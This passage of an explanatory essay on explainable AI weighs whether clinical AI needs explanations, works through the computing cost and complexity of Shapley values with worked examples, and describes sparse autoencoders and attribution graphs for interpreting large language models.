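Clinicians and developers also use words differently. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues find that computer scientists tend to discuss interpretability as a link between inputs and outputs, while medical experts talk about whether users can understand and justify a result. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a similar division between engineers, who want to see a model's inner workings, and clinicians, who ask whether its output is clinically relevant. In the insulin study, endocrinologists called an explanation correct if it agreed with medical knowledge, but a computer scientist could reasonably expect "correct" to mean that it matched what the network did.

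Research with clinicians and patient records usually requires ethics approval too. The melanoma study had approval from seven universities and hospitals, and Haas, Högemann and Thomas needed it before collecting the blood results for their prototype. Testing in real care is even harder because, as Haas and colleagues point out, European rules generally require a system to be certified as a medical device before doctors use it on patients, and developers must demonstrate transparency before it can be certified. Researchers therefore test prototypes on invented or past cases, which do not show how clinicians would behave at work.

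### Whether clinical AI needs explanations

Given these costs and small benefits, hospitals might do better to spend the money on testing whether the AI works. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 publications on this dispute and finds no consensus and no trend towards one.

The best-known argument for putting performance first comes from the bioethicist Alex John London. Like Afroogh and colleagues in their comparison with paracetamol, he points out that medicine already relies on treatments nobody fully understands. He argues that careful testing is often more reliable than a theory about why something should work, and that choosing a less accurate tool puts patients at risk. If an opaque system detected 95% of cancers and an explainable one detected 90%, the explainable system would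 miss 50 more patients out of every 1,000 with cancer.

A practical guide for doctors, *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), is close to this view. It lists seven questions to ask before trusting a clinical AI tool, including which decision it changes, whether its developers studied similar patients and what happens when it is wrong. None of the seven is about how the model reached a particular prediction. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) also gives London some support, despite its title. Its 121 participants received either information about the AI's performance or one of two kinds of explanation. Each of the three groups detected 60% to 62% of the infected patients.

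Critics reply that an AI system is less predictable than a drug when it moves to a new setting. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists in development, but in a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images because the lighting was poor. This is a good argument for testing the system again in each new hospital, but a weaker one for explanations, since a heatmap would not have made those images gradable. Blackman and Veerapen also argue that doctors can judge whether a black box suits their patients if its developers are open about the training data and tests.

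Explanations are more useful against errors that testing can miss. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that relied partly on whether a priest had visited. Such a model can pass a test on records from the same hospital, because priests visited dying patients in those records too, but it may fail once visiting habits change. The pneumonia model could have passed a similar test, because the test records would also have come from patients who had received intensive treatment. In both examples, a close look at the model exposed the weakness.

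Another reply is that an accurate model does not guarantee that doctors will make accurate decisions. People may ignore good advice, as the emergency physicians did, or follow bad advice, as Jabbour's participants did. This is a stronger reason to test doctors and AI together than to provide explanations, because explanations were available in both studies and did not solve the problem.

Blackman and Veerapen accept that the case against black boxes that act without a doctor is compelling, but object that many authors apply the same arguments to tools that only advise doctors. The experiments suggest that there is a good case for having developers and domain experts examine a model's reasoning before a hospital uses it, but a much weaker one for attaching a heatmap to every prediction.

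Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues take a middle position and ask for explanations that are sufficient for the clinical situation rather than complete. One of their examples is an AI that distinguishes melanomas from moles very well, but only in good-quality pictures. A doctor who knows this can disregard its answer when a picture is blurred, without understanding the mathematics. The developer has to explain this limitation only once and doesn't have to compute a new explanation for each patient.

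## The computing cost of Shapley values

The bar chart that most of the German clinicians preferred came from SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which bases its scores on game theory. Calculating those scores exactly may require running the model on an enormous number of altered inputs. Abusitta, Li and Fung (2024), in *Survey on Explainable AI*, list efficiency and scalability among the four major problems of XAI. SHAP is a good test of that judgment because researchers have measured how much computation it needs and proved for which models exact scores are hard to compute.

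### Three features, eight subsets

Game theorists use Shapley values to divide a sum of money fairly among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are input features, and the sum is the difference between one prediction and the average prediction.

Suppose a small lending model scores applicants from 0 to 100 by income (A), repayment record (B) and application number (C). Let v(S) be the average score when the model knows only the features in the set S. Most models can't leave a feature blank, so the software fills in the missing ones from other applicants' files, called background records, and averages the results. For one applicant, with invented numbers, this gives:

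| Features known | v |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| A | 30 |
| B | 20 |
| C | 10 |
| A and B | 60 |
| A and C | 30 |
| B and C | 20 |
| A, B and C | 60 |

We then reveal her features one at a time. If her income comes before her repayment record, income adds 20 points and the repayment record adds 30. If the repayment record comes first, it adds only 10, and income then adds 40. Income comes before the repayment record in half of the six possible orders, so its average contribution is 30. The repayment record's average is 20, and the application number, which never adds anything, gets 0. The three values sum to 50, the difference between her score of 60 and the average of 10.

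The general formula for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all n features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For income, the four possible sets are none, B, C, and B with C:

φ_A = ⅓ · 20 + ⅙ · 40 + ⅙ · 20 + ⅓ · 40 = 30

### From eight subsets to a billion

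Each new feature doubles the number of subsets, so n features have 2ⁿ. The table assumes that one run of the model takes a millisecond.

| Features | Subsets | One run per subset | 100 background records per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 milliseconds | 0.8 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes | 29 hours |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 12 days | 3.4 years |

The usual solution is to sample subsets of features. With 2,000 random subsets and 100 background records, one explanation takes 200,000 model runs, or a little over three minutes, however many features there are. That is fast enough for a model developer investigating one strange refusal. Explaining a million decisions would take 200 billion runs, or more than six years on one machine.

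LIME also starts from scratch for every case, but it takes less time than SHAP. At the same speed, 5,000 variants take five seconds, so a million decisions would take 58 days. Most of the time saved comes from running each variant once instead of averaging over 100 background records. If SHAP used a single reference applicant, 2,000 subsets would need only 2,000 runs, fewer than LIME.

A millisecond per run is reasonable for a program that scores applicants one after another. A graphics processor (GPU) can score many altered applications at once, which is much faster for a small neural network. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) timed ExactSHAP, a program that works through every subset. On the German credit data set, with 20 features and 100 background records, each explanation took 9 seconds, compared with 29 hours at a millisecond per run. The GPU was doing more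 than 11 million runs per second. At that speed, one GPU could explain 10,000 applications exactly in 25 hours. The card they used, an Nvidia L40S, draws at most about 350 watts, so it would use less than one watt-hour per explanation.

But even on a GPU, ExactSHAP ran out of memory on every data set with more than 20 features. With enough memory, 30 features would still take about a thousand times as long as 20, or two and a half hours per applicant.

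### Which models are hard to explain exactly

A more efficient method might compute Shapley values without going through the subsets. Whether one exists depends on the model and on how the software fills in missing features.

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a large sudoku has any solution, and a #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because anyone who knows the count also knows whether it is zero. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for either kind of problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists, a belief they write as P ≠ NP.

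There are two main ways to fill in missing features from real records. One keeps the applicant's known features and copies the rest from a background record, which ignores correlations. The other respects correlations by using only records that match the applicant on the known features. Suppose a model outputs 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one, based only on income. Half of all applicants have high incomes, and only they have long job tenure. For a high-income applicant, the method that ignores correlations assigns income a Shapley value of 0.5 and tenure a value of 0. The method that respects correlations assigns each 0.25, because knowing her tenure reveals her income.

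*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves most of the results in the first and last columns of the next table. The middle column comes from *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | Independent features | Real records, ignoring correlations | Real records, respecting correlations |
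|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, and ensembles that add up their trees' scores | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | #P-hard |
| Tree ensembles that decide by majority vote | #P-hard | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Neural networks with sigmoid (S-shaped) units | #P-hard | No polynomial-time method unless P = NP | #P-hard |

If the features are independent, computing Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove this by showing how to get one from the other. For n yes-or-no features, they compute the average output under about n slightly different sets of probabilities, then solve the resulting equations for the Shapley values. The average is easy to compute for a decision tree because every case ends at exactly one leaf, so the leaves can be handled separately.

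Computing Shapley values that respect correlations between features is #P-hard on real records, even for a model that simply copies one feature, like the income model above. Those values gave half the credit to job tenure, which the model did not use, much like the bank's false letter about "employment stability". For an applicant who wants to know what the model used, ignoring correlations takes less computation and gives a more faithful answer. Its weakness is that it tests the model on impossible people, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years in her job.

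Logistic regression is the most surprising hard case. It adds up weighted features and then squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Anyone can read its weights, yet exact Shapley values for the probability are #P-hard, even with independent features. For the sum before squeezing, they take one line:

φᵢ = wᵢ · (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of feature i and xᵢ is the applicant's value for that feature. A bank can therefore avoid the problem by explaining its credit score in points instead of percentages.

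The same choice arises with tree ensembles, which can count votes or add up scores. Marzouk and colleagues show why majority voting makes Shapley values hard to compute. Their construction starts with m conditions on yes-or-no facts, each with three alternatives, such as "has savings or owns a house or has no debts". Deciding whether any application could meet all m conditions is a classic NP-complete problem. Each condition gets one tree, which votes yes if the condition holds and an extra feature is switched on. Another m − 1 trees always vote no. Yes wins only if all m conditions hold and the extra feature is on, so that feature has a Shapley value above zero exactly when some application meets every condition. A fast way to compute the value would therefore solve the NP-complete problem quickly too. If the ensemble adds up scores instead, software can compute Shapley values for each tree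 separately and sum them.

The computing cost also depends on the shape of a neural network. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, studied binarized networks, whose weights and signals can only be −1 or +1. They found that exact Shapley values take polynomial time to compute when the width (the number of units per layer) is bounded, but remain hard to compute when the number of layers is fixed instead. Few developers would choose a narrow binarized network for its accuracy, so the result is more useful for understanding what makes the computation hard.

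Exact Shapley values can be hard to compute even for additive models, which are usually considered interpretable. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves that computing exact SHAP values is #P-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in #P, for two common kinds of additive model that predict a number. That proof doesn't cover features with few enough values to list. For yes-or-no decisions, the result holds for every kind of additive model, even when the features' values can be listed.

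Later papers often state these results imprecisely. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) cites Van den Broeck and colleagues for the "NP-hardness" of explaining logistic regression and sigmoid networks, although the original result is #P-hardness. The claim is correct, since #P-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-hard ones, but it is weaker than what was proved. The confusion may come partly from a separate NP-hardness result in the original paper, which concerns deciding whether a feature's score exceeds a given threshold when the features are correlated in a particular simple way.

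All these results are about exact values in the worst case. They don't rule out good estimates or mean that a particular network is slow to explain. The German data set, for example, took 9 seconds.

### Why tree models are fast

For tree ensembles that add up scores, the standard method is TreeSHAP. Its speed comes from the fact that a leaf depends only on the features tested on the path to it. In a tree six levels deep, that is at most six features and 64 subsets, even if the bank knows 3,000 facts about each applicant. TreeSHAP doesn't list even those 64. As it moves down the tree, it keeps a running total for subsets of each size and combines the totals at the leaves. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the running time as

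O(T · L · D²)

for T trees with L leaves each and depth D. With 1,000 trees, 64 leaves and depth 6, that is about 2.3 million basic steps, against a billion subsets for a 30-feature model with no such structure.

Researchers are still making this faster. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, start from a different way of writing the Shapley value. Include each of the other features with probability p, work out how much feature i adds on average, and then average over all p from 0 to 1. In the three-feature example, income adds 20 points without the repayment record and 40 with it, so

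φ_A = ∫₀¹ (20 + 20p) dp = 30

The expression inside the integral is a straight line, so its value at p = ½ gives the exact answer. Real trees produce more complicated curves, but Wettenstein and colleagues found that eight values of p were enough to match the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. On 12 benchmark models, their method was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor and 1.84 to 6.95 times as fast as the existing GPU version. The ordinary-processor version is now part of the code of XGBoost, a popular library for tree ensembles, so XGBoost users will get the speed without changing their own programs.

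Explaining a tree model's prediction takes milliseconds. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports that a method called Linear TreeSHAP took between 7 and 87 milliseconds per prediction on five text-classification data sets, with 100 or 300 trees per model. Even at 87 milliseconds each, a bank could explain 10,000 applications in about 15 minutes.

These times are for the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, which replaces background records with counts that the tree stored during training. The version that uses real background records takes longer. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) confirms that its running time in the standard SHAP software grows in proportion to the number of records. The same paper introduces a faster algorithm whose results differed from the standard software's by at most 0.00001, so it lost practically no accuracy in this case.

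Slow software can still cancel out the speed advantage of tree models. In *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025), explaining 100 predictions of a 100-tree forest took more than 14 times as long as training the forest. A bank that wants to know how long its explanations will take should time its own system rather than rely on published formulas.

### Estimates and guarantees for neural networks

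Neural networks have no such shortcut, so most users settle for estimates. The best-known method is KernelSHAP, which fits a weighted sum to sampled subsets much as LIME does, but gives a subset S a different weight:

w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. With these weights, and with the sum required to match the model when no features or all features are included, fitting the sum to every subset gives the exact Shapley values. In the three-feature example, these are 30, 20 and 0. The fitted sum is off by 10 points for four of the six remaining subsets. It predicts a score of 40 for income alone, for example, but the model gives 30. Exact Shapley values can therefore divide the credit correctly without reproducing the model's score for every subset.

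Boetius and colleagues tested KernelSHAP on neural networks for three data sets with more than 20 features. With as many samples as their GPU's memory allowed, one run took between 1 and 4 seconds. A single run didn't show how far off the estimates were, so they repeated each run 100 times, which took 346, 123 and 351 seconds for the three data sets.

Their own method, VeriSHAP, calculates a guaranteed range and narrows it until the range is small enough or the value is exact. Instead of examining subsets one by one, it examines large groups of them, and for each group it works out the least and the most that a feature could add. Income in the three-feature example shows how this works. At first all four subsets form one group, and income adds between 20 and 40 points, so its Shapley value must lie in that range. VeriSHAP then splits the group by whether the repayment record is known. Without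 it, income always adds exactly 20, and with it, exactly 40. Each half has a weight of ½, so the value is

½ · 20 + ½ · 40 = 30

Two groups were enough for four subsets. On a large network, grouping can avoid much more computation, because one bound may hold for millions of subsets.

| Data set | Subsets | ExactSHAP | VeriSHAP, within 10% of the output | VeriSHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2²⁰ | 9 s | 16 s | 20 s |
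| Auto | 2²⁵ | Out of memory | 81 s | 316 s |
| Breast Cancer | 2³⁰ | Out of memory | 49 s | Not finished |
| Sonar | 2⁶⁰ | Out of memory | 13 s | Not finished |

The size of a problem is a poor guide to how long VeriSHAP will take. It bounded the values for Sonar, which has more than 10¹⁸ subsets, within 13 seconds, but failed to find tight bounds within ten minutes for three data sets with fewer than 60 features. The type of unit in the network also affected the time. On one data set, exact values took 25 seconds for a network with piecewise-linear units and 670 seconds for one with smoothly curved units. A margin of 10% of the output may be too wide for an applicant to learn which of two similar reasons counted more.

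Another option is to train a second network to produce the values directly. FastSHAP is the best-known explainer of this kind. Once trained, it needs only one quick calculation per applicant. If training took 100 million runs of the bank's model and sampling took 200,000 runs per decision, FastSHAP would require less computing overall after 500 decisions. However, the bank would have to retrain the explainer whenever it changed the lending model, and the explainer can be wrong about unusual applicants without anyone noticing.

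### A prompt of 1,000 words

Shapley values are much harder to compute for language models, because each word of a prompt can be an input feature and each run of the model is far slower. A prompt of 1,000 words has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, a number with 302 digits.

Suppose the software deletes the words left out of each subset, so that it needs no background records, and the model takes one second per run. Sampling 2,000 subsets would take 33 minutes. The subsets contain about half the words on average, so the model would process about a million words to explain a 1,000-word prompt. A million such explanations would take 63 years if the model ran them one at a time. If the software instead filled the gaps in 100 different ways, as for the loan applications, a single explanation would take more than two days.

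The results would also be imprecise, since 2,000 runs for 1,000 words provide only two measurements per word. Scoring larger pieces of text can help. If the software divides the prompt into 20 passages of 50 words, the same 2,000 runs provide 100 measurements per passage, but the user no longer learns which word mattered. Boetius and colleagues similarly grouped the pixels in an image of a handwritten digit into 64 patches. VeriSHAP then found exact values in 34 seconds, partly because the network's output stayed the same for many combinations of patches.

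SPEX, a method published in 2025, keeps the individual words but assumes that only a few combinations of them have much influence. It deletes words in a pattern borrowed from error-correcting codes, which lets it identify those combinations from comparatively few runs of the model. It handles inputs of around 1,000 features, where earlier methods for finding combinations managed about 20. On long inputs it reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% better than methods that score each word separately. The assumption fails if many combinations each have a little influence, and even when it holds, SPEX doesn't calculate Shapley values. With 2,000 runs available, SPEX is still probably more useful than a thousand noisy scores.

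### What speed costs in faithfulness and stability

Sampling makes explanations unstable, and making them more stable takes much more computing. In the three-feature example, income adds either 20 or 40 points, depending on the order. If the software averages 100 random orders, its estimate of 30 will typically be off by about 1 point. Reducing that error to 0.1 takes 10,000 orders, or a hundred times the computing. An error of 1 point doesn't matter when two reasons have scores of 30 and 20, but if the scores are 30.2 and 30.0, the applicant may get a different main reason each time the bank runs the software.

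Better sampling helps somewhat. Boetius and colleagues used their exact values to compare three estimators on neural networks. LeverageSHAP, a newer estimator, had smaller errors than KernelSHAP. The third, TreeMSR, did well on some data sets and badly on others, which a user would have had trouble noticing without the exact values.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP doesn't sample, so it gives the same answer every time. But because it relies on how each tree is built, it can give different explanations for two trees that make the same predictions, as Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge. An applicant could then get a different explanation after the model is rebuilt, even if the new model treats everybody exactly as before. A faithful explanation should change only if the model's behaviour does. The version with background records avoids this problem and is still fast, so the extra computation is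 probably worthwhile for a bank that sends explanations to customers.

Fast calculations can also be inaccurate. Shapley values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, as 30, 20 and 0 add up to 50, so software can check its results with little computation. *QuadraSHAP* used this check and found that numerical errors grew as trees got deeper, becoming so large that short running times were no longer very meaningful. Wettenstein and colleagues report the same weakness in Linear TreeSHAP.

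DeepSHAP is a fast method for neural networks that passes credit backwards from the output, layer by layer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it as exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers if there is a single reference input. (A ReLU unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.) This claim is too strong, as an example with one ReLU unit shows. Suppose the output is ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2), and both features are 1 for the applicant and 0 for the reference. The output is 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise, so the features contribute equally and each has a Shapley value of ½. DeepSHAP divides the credit in proportion to the weights, giving ⅓ to x₁ and ⅔ to x₂. These values add up to the right total, so checking the sum would not catch the mistake.

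Some researchers avoid the heavy computation of explaining a complex model by training a tree ensemble to imitate it and running TreeSHAP on the ensemble. The resulting Shapley values are exact only for the ensemble, so researchers still have to compare its predictions with the original model's, ideally on cases similar to the one being explained.

A cruder alternative is to use importance scores that a forest can produce with almost no extra computation. In *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking*, such scores were about 50 times as fast to compute as SHAP with 100 trees, and agreed with it exactly on the most important features in 77% of cases. That may be good enough for a developer who wants a rough idea of what the model relies on, but not for a letter to a refused applicant.

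### Whether cost is a barrier for tabular data

Garouani and colleagues say that the available LIME and SHAP software does not scale well, and that many organizations cannot explain decisions quickly enough for their users. They add that most explanation tools don't work with models built on systems that spread large data sets across many machines. That last problem is real, but solving it requires better engineering rather than a formula that takes less computation.

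For most lending models, computing Shapley values is no longer a serious obstacle. Tree ensembles are widely used on tabular data, and explaining them takes milliseconds. Explaining a neural network with 20 features takes seconds on one GPU. For networks with 20 to about 60 features, a bank can often get guaranteed bounds on the values in under five minutes. If it can't, it can estimate the values by sampling and report the spread of the estimates.

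Computing time matters more the sooner the applicant needs the explanation. A bank that refuses loans by letter can compute its explanations overnight and may only have to explain the refusals. Someone refused a phone contract in a shop will not wait 9 seconds for each altered version of the offer, let alone five minutes, so the shop would need a tree model or a learned explainer.

Computing time still matters for tabular data if the user wants more than one score per feature. A developer may want to know which features work together, as income and the repayment record do in the example, and 100 features form 4,950 pairs. Wettenstein and colleagues sped up the calculation of pairwise scores for trees by 3.8 to 58 times on an ordinary processor, and report speedups of up to 1,200 times for larger groups of features. Nothing comparable is available for neural networks with hundreds of features,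 so a bank that insists on exact values would do better to choose a different model.

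## Explaining the internals of large language models

Shapley values can score how much each word in a prompt contributes to the output. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the computation needed as growing exponentially with the number of words. The scores also don't show what the model computed between the prompt and the output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe what happens there by finding learned features inside the model and tracing how they combine.

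Much of XAI research now addresses this problem. Of the 617 conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues counted, 31% covered explanations built from concepts, including the learned features described below, making this the most common topic. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) still describes the explanation of language models as in its "early stages of development". The subject is a good test of the complaint about scalability because several developers have published how much computing, storage and human work their methods require.

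### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token becomes a long list of numbers that passes through dozens of layers. Each layer updates this list, which researchers call the residual stream, by adding to its numbers. A layer has two main parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons, processes each token's list separately. The numbers computed at any point in the model are called its activations.

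The texts that most activate a single neuron in a large language model often have nothing in common, which makes it hard to interpret the model one neuron at a time. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) calls this response to unrelated contexts polysemanticity. The usual hypothesis, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts.

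Suppose a tiny model has two neurons but has to keep track of three subjects. With invented numbers, its activations might be:

| Subject of the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overdrafts | 3 | 0 |
| Violins | 0 | 4 |
| Lisbon | 3 | 4 |

Someone who studied only neuron 1 would find that it responds to texts about both overdrafts and Lisbon, and would not see what connects them. The subject can be identified only from both neurons together, and their combined activity can be pictured as a direction on a graph with one axis per neuron. Only two directions on that graph can be at right angles to each other, so three subjects have to overlap. With thousands of dimensions, a model can use far more directions that are nearly at right angles and so interfere with each other very little.

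### How a sparse autoencoder separates learned features

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that developers train on the first one's activations. Its encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list f, which has one number for the strength of each learned feature. Its decoder tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

The matrices W and the offsets b are what the autoencoder learns. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one learned feature. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths:

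loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

A larger λ makes the autoencoder use fewer features at a time and accept a worse reconstruction.

In the tiny model, let the three directions be (1, 0) for overdrafts, (0, 1) for violins and (0.6, 0.8) for Lisbon, with λ = 0.1 and both offsets of the decoder at zero. The model reads a text and its activations are (3, 4). The autoencoder could account for them in several ways:

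| Overdrafts | Violins | Lisbon | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two rows both rebuild the activations perfectly, so the penalty decides between them, and it is lower for the one with a single active feature. This assumes that such activations usually come from one feature rather than a combination. If a text were about somebody overdrawing an account to buy a violin, the activations would also be (3, 4), and the autoencoder would wrongly activate the Lisbon feature. The model's later layers could not distinguish this text from one about Lisbon either, so superposition works only if such combinations are rare.

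The penalty also makes feature strengths slightly too low. A Lisbon strength of 4.95 gives a slightly lower loss than 5, because the penalty falls by more than the error rises. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this shrinkage by removing the penalty and keeping only the k strongest features for each token. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) sets a threshold for each feature, counts any strength below it as zero, and penalises the number of active features instead of their strength.

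Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should learn, so people or other models have to work out afterwards what each feature represents. The best-known example is a feature found in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*). Nearly all of its strongest activations were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and some weaker ones were on similar bridges and other monuments. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text.

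### What it costs

Eight months before that paper, Anthropic's researchers had shown that the method worked on a single-layer model, but a major worry was that it would be impractical for larger ones. Their three autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet covered only the middle layer. OpenAI's researchers followed a month later with one layer of GPT-4, about five sixths of the way through the model. Google DeepMind then covered every layer of two small open models. Its second release, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gemma Scope 2*, covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models. The storage figure for that release comes from Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

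| Date and source | Model | Learned features | Computing and data | Effect of using the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, one layer | 1, 4 and 34 million | No total published | At least 65% of the variance in activations explained |
| June 2024, Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, one layer | 16 million | Training on 40 billion tokens | Prediction loss of a model with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute |
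| August 2024, Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2, all layers of the 2B and 9B models and three of the 27B | Over 30 million in more than 400 autoencoders | Over 20% of GPT-3's training compute; about 20 pebibytes stored | Varies by layer and site; largest in the residual stream |
| December 2025, McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, all layers, 270M to 27B | Up to 1 million per autoencoder | No compute total; about 110 petabytes stored; over 1 trillion weights trained | Varies by layer and site; largest in the residual stream |

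(2B means a model with about two billion weights.)

The storage is so large because activations take up far more space than text. Google DeepMind stored about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens at one of over a hundred places in the 9B model, or roughly 14 kilobytes per token. A token of English is about four characters long, so the activations take up more than 3,000 times as much space as the text. Even so, Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again.

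Training an autoencoder takes a lot of computation, but using it on a new prompt takes only one run of the model and a little arithmetic. SHAP, by contrast, needs many runs of the model for every explanation. An autoencoder can also be reused after some changes to the model. Autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B worked nearly as well on the version tuned for chat, judging by how much worse the model's predictions became. A new generation of models does need new autoencoders, which Gemma Scope 2 supplies.

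Large AI companies can afford to train a comprehensive set of sparse autoencoders, but most university departments can't. Lieberum and colleagues say this cost limits research outside industry, so they released theirs for free. This helps researchers who are willing to study the models Google chose. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, for instance, could draw on Gemma Scope 2 to examine what further training does to a model. But the free sets don't help outsiders examine a commercial model whose weights are secret, which is probably the kind a bank's chatbot would run on.

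### What the reconstruction leaves out

An autoencoder's faithfulness depends partly on how much of the original computation its reconstruction preserves. Researchers test this by replacing the model's activations with the reconstructed ones and observing how the model's predictions change.

The result can look excellent or poor depending on the comparison. OpenAI's autoencoder preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance when measured against a baseline that replaces the activations at the chosen layer with zeros, which ruins the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues consider this measure too flattering, because even a bad reconstruction beats zeros. They prefer to estimate how much pretraining a model would need to predict text as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstructed activations, which was 10% of what GPT-4 had received. The reconstruction therefore lost the improvement GPT-4 had gained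 from the other 90% of its pretraining, and that part may matter most for understanding how the model does difficult things.

Larger models make the problem worse. With the same number of features active per token, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI needed larger autoencoders to reconstruct a larger model's activations equally well, and adding features reduced the error more slowly. Many features also went unused. In the largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, 65% of the 34 million features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million usable. This was partly an engineering problem. The OpenAI team initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a training objective for inactive features, and only 7% of their 16 million features remained inactive.

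A bigger autoencoder can split one concept into several as well as find new ones. A single feature for Lisbon in a small autoencoder may become several in a large one, perhaps for the city's trams, football clubs and airport. Researchers call this feature splitting and do not know whether it makes the features more or less useful. It also means that there is no fixed count of the concepts in a model, because the number depends on the size of the autoencoder.

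Researchers also do not agree on how to judge the quality of a sparse autoencoder. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no consensus on a reliable measure and called sparse autoencoders "still an immature technique". A year later, after using considerably more storage, McDougall and colleagues repeated the sentence about consensus almost word for word. Researchers had spent money to cover more layers and larger models in that year, but they still had no agreed test of quality.

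### One attribution graph

A list of active features shows which concepts are present at one place in the model, but not how the model got from the prompt to its answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) represents that process as an attribution graph. In one example, an 18-layer model receives the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model can't have memorised the answer.

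They build the graph in these steps:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder. An autoencoder rebuilds its own input, but a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its learned features can stand in for the neurons. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. They run the prompt and add the transcoder's errors back in, so that the result matches the original model exactly. They also freeze attention, which means taking as given which earlier tokens the model drew on.
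3. They draw a node for every active feature, every token of the prompt, every error and every likely output, and calculate how strongly each node influences the later ones.
4. They prune the graph to the nodes and connections with most influence on the output.
5. A researcher inspects the remaining features, names them and groups similar ones.
6. The researcher tests the resulting account by changing features in the original model.

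Freezing attention makes the third step simple. The influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the source is and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection on this prompt. The influences on a feature add up to its total input. With invented numbers, suppose a feature for saying "DAG" receives 4 from one source (an activity of 8 times a weight of 0.5), 3 from another and 2 from a third. Its input is 9, and the source with 4 accounts for 44% of it. No sampling is needed, unlike with most Shapley values.

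The graph for the acronym has three main paths. The word "Digital" activates features for producing D as the first letter of the output, "Analytics" activates features for A as the second, and "Group" activates features for G as the third. All three lead to features for producing "DAG", which lead to the output. Other features represent that the text is in the middle of an acronym and that the N is already there. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it affected the output by steering attention, which their method doesn't explain.

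Anthropic's researchers later wrote that for many prompts the graphs were useless because they lacked information about attention, and the main thing to explain was why the model attended to certain tokens. They have since extended the method to trace this.

Another weakness is that the graph describes a substitute for the model. Without the corrections in step 2, the substitute built with the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in only about half of the test cases. The test was fairly hard because it excluded tokens that the model had predicted with more than 80% confidence. With the corrections, the outputs always match, but the corrections appear in the graph as errors with nothing leading into them. Matching outputs also don't prove that the substitute works the same way as the model, which is the objection that Afroogh and colleagues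 could raise against LIME.

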